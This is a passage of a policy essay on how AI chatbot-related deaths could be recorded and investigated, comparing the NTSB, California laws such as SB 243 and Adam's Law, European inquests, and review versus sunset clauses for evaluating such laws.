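The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents whether or not the press covers them. Airlines must notify it of accidents immediately. For a major crash, it sends a team to collect the wreckage and recordings, and invites the airline, the manufacturer and the unions to contribute technical knowledge, though their lawyers and insurers can't take part. The board then publishes the evidence, determines a probable cause and makes recommendations.

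The NTSB can't make rules or punish anyone. Its influence comes from its reputation and from a law that requires the Department of Transportation to answer its recommendations within 90 days. Another law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to hide what went wrong.

By the NTSB's own count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. This is an impressive record, but a small change to a manual counts as much as a new national rule, and some recommendations took decades to be adopted. The road-safety regulator did not adopt the safety assessments that the board recommended after Elaine Herzberg's death.

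The National Transportation Safety Board covers roads much less thoroughly than aviation. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, and the board investigates only a small number of those crashes, choosing ones that seem important. Publicity can easily influence that choice. A similar board for AI would have an additional problem, because harmful conversations are easier to overlook than plane crashes and leave nothing for a passer-by to find.

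### Following one death

A hypothetical 45-year-old Californian dies by suicide in 2028 after months of talking to a general-purpose chatbot. His sister finds the conversations but doesn't contact a reporter or a lawyer. The table shows where his death would appear.

| Channel | Would it record the death? | What would be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Death certificate | Yes, as a suicide | The chatbot |
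| Federal database of violent deaths | Yes, without his name | The chatbot, unless police or coroner's files mention it |
| Company's channel under Adam's Law | Probably not, since it concerns risks to children | Everything |
| Attorney general's complaints channel | Only if his sister complains | Possibly everything, since nobody has to publish complaints |
| Yearly reports under SB 243 | No, but they would count any crisis referrals he received | The fact that he died |
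| SB 53 | No | Everything |
| AI Incident Database | Only if someone makes the case public | Everything |
| Child death review | No, because of his age | Everything |
| NTSB | No, because it covers transport | Everything |

California could count his death and the chatbot's crisis referrals separately, with nothing to connect them. The outcome might be better in Europe. If he had lived in Leeds, a coroner would have held an inquest even without any press interest, and could have written to the company if his sister had mentioned his conversations with the chatbot. In Lyon, the company might have had to report his death to the AI Office, but only after learning about it.

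An inexpensive improvement would be to add a question about chatbots to the forms that American coroners and police complete after a suicide. Investigators would need a lawful way to see the conversations, but families may reasonably want them kept private. A "yes" would not show that the chatbot contributed to the death, since many suicidal people use chatbots anyway. But researchers could at least find and compare cases, including those in which a chatbot persuaded someone to get help.

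### Can data change the law without a story?

Legislators often ignore good data until something terrible happens. In 1969 two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people, and the NTSB began recommending technology that stops a train automatically if the driver makes a mistake. Congress did not require it for almost forty years. In September 2008, a driver who had been texting passed a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and his commuter train hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks, Congress passed a law requiring the technology, and President Bush signed it that October. Railways finished installing it in 2020.

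Four decades of expert advice achieved less than one notorious crash, which is a serious objection to relying on incident reports alone. But the advice was still valuable. By the time Congress was ready to act, when what Kingdon calls a policy window opened, the investigators had already proposed what to require.

Reporting systems can also help lawmakers find people to testify. If a review team finds 30 similar deaths, officials could choose cases that represent the group and ask those families if they would like to testify. Legislators would then hear from real people and know how common their experiences were. Some families will refuse, and officials may prefer cases that suit their own policies, so the statistics should be published alongside the testimony.

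### Testing a law after it passes

When legislators act on one story, they can include a review clause, which requires someone to check the law against wider evidence by a set date. A sunset clause ends the law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that. Adam's Law contains neither clause.

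A sunset clause forces lawmakers to renew a law or let it expire, even if they don't have enough evidence to decide well. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, even though a government-funded evaluation that year found that it was too early to judge the ban's effect on gun crime. A sunset clause would also give companies another chance to lobby against a safety law, possibly after the public had forgotten the case behind it. For chatbot laws, a review that leaves the law in force seems more suitable.

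The review would need measures that can detect a law's effect. Suppose 150 children in a state die by suicide each year and a chatbot law prevents ten of those deaths. The yearly total typically varies by about 12 through chance alone, so a reviewer who compared one year with the next could easily miss the improvement. More frequent events would be more informative, such as hospital visits for self-harm, dangerous replies in standard tests, and false alerts to parents. Comparing these with trends in states without the law, as researchers did for New York's sepsis rules, would help to separate the law's effect from other changes.

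California's legislators could still add a review to Adam's Law. If it took place in 2030, reviewers would have at least some evidence from the complaints channel and the first audits, and could examine whether adults' complaints involve the same failures as children's. Legislators would also have to give the reviewers access to the full audit reports, which are currently confidential.
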